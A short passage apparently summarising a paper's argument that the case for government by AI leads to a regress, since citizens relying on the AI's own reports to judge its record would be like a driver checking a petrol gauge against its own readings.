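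The paper calls this the strongest case for government by AI, but argues that it leads to a regress. Citizens would have to compare the AI's record with what would have happened without it. They would need a good measure of success to do that, and they may need the abilities they lack to tell whether the measure is good. The patient can at least see whether she gets better. Citizens who relied on the AI to tell them how well its decisions had turned out would be like Vogel's driver, who relied on her petrol gauge's own readings to check that it was accurate.
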